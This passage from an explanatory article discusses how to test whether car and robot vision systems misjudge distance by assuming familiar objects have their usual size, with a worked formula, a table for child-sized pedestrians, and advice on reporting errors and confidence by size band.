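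Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, uses a wider range of targets. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* lists a car, an adult pedestrian, a child pedestrian, an adult cyclist and a motorcyclist. Euro NCAP also tests whether a car's performance holds up when conditions change. For frontal collisions, the headings in its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) cover speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstruction and glare, but not target size.

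Euro NCAP does vary body size for people inside the car. From 2026, its frontal crash tests consider a wider range of driver and passenger body types, including children and older people. The reason for the change is that protection designed around one kind of body may fail others, and that reasoning applies equally to people in front of the car.

The public VLM benchmarks Metric VQA, QuantiPhy, SpatialTunnel and CueClash don't test distance estimates for familiar objects of unusual size. What robot makers and AI laboratories test internally is less clear. A natural test for a robot arm would be an espresso cup placed among ordinary cups.

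### What a useful test would report

Comparing look-alike objects, such as the tennis ball and the football, shows whether a model relies on remembered size. A safety test also has to show how large the resulting errors are and which objects they affect. If a system gives remembered size a weight *w* and its other cues are correct, then

$$\ln\frac{\hat Z}{Z}=-w\,\ln\frac{H}{H_{\text{usual}}}$$

The left side is the signed error, positive when the estimate is too far. Plotting it against the object's size relative to the norm for its category should give a straight line with a slope of −*w*. The table shows the estimates for people standing 20 m away, taking 1.7 m as the usual height.

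| Height | Share of usual height | Full reliance (*w* = 1) | Half weight (*w* = 0.5) | No reliance (*w* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 m | 50% | 40.0 m | 28.3 m | 20 m |
| 1.2 m | 71% | 28.3 m | 23.8 m | 20 m |
| 1.7 m | 100% | 20.0 m | 20.0 m | 20 m |
| 2.0 m | 118% | 17.0 m | 18.4 m | 20 m |

The tester should report the error separately for each band of relative size. A single signed average can hide large errors, because if half the objects are half the usual size and the rest are twice the usual size, their logarithmic errors cancel exactly. An average of absolute errors avoids this cancellation, but it can't show whether the car would brake too late or too early.

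The test should also record the system's confidence in its distance estimate. A system that classifies the child as an adult, and allows only for the spread of adult heights, would give a 90 per cent range of about 26 to 31 m, far from the true distance of 20 m. A better system would account for the possibility that the figure is a child and give a range that includes 20 m. The car could then slow down early, while it was still uncertain whether the figure was a child or an adult.

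The overall figure can hide the failure here too. Suppose the stated range is meant to contain the true distance 90 per cent of the time, but does so for 91 per cent of adults and no children. If one pedestrian in a hundred is a child, the overall figure is still about 90 per cent.

Testers could get part of this information from existing braking tests. A car currently passes or fails according to whether it touches the target, which doesn't show the car's estimate of the target's distance. But the US procedure already defines when the warning starts and the distance to the target. If a car warns its driver 30 m from a 1.7 m tall dummy and estimates distance entirely by assuming that height, the expected warning distance for a 1.2 m tall dummy in the same scenario is 21.2 m.

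Such a difference wouldn't prove that remembered size was the cause, since the car might detect a smaller dummy later. Equal distances wouldn't rule it out either, because a car that uses radar or the growth of the image could warn at the right moment even if its camera's distance estimate was wrong. The tester would therefore also need the system's record of when it detected the dummy and its estimate of the dummy's distance.
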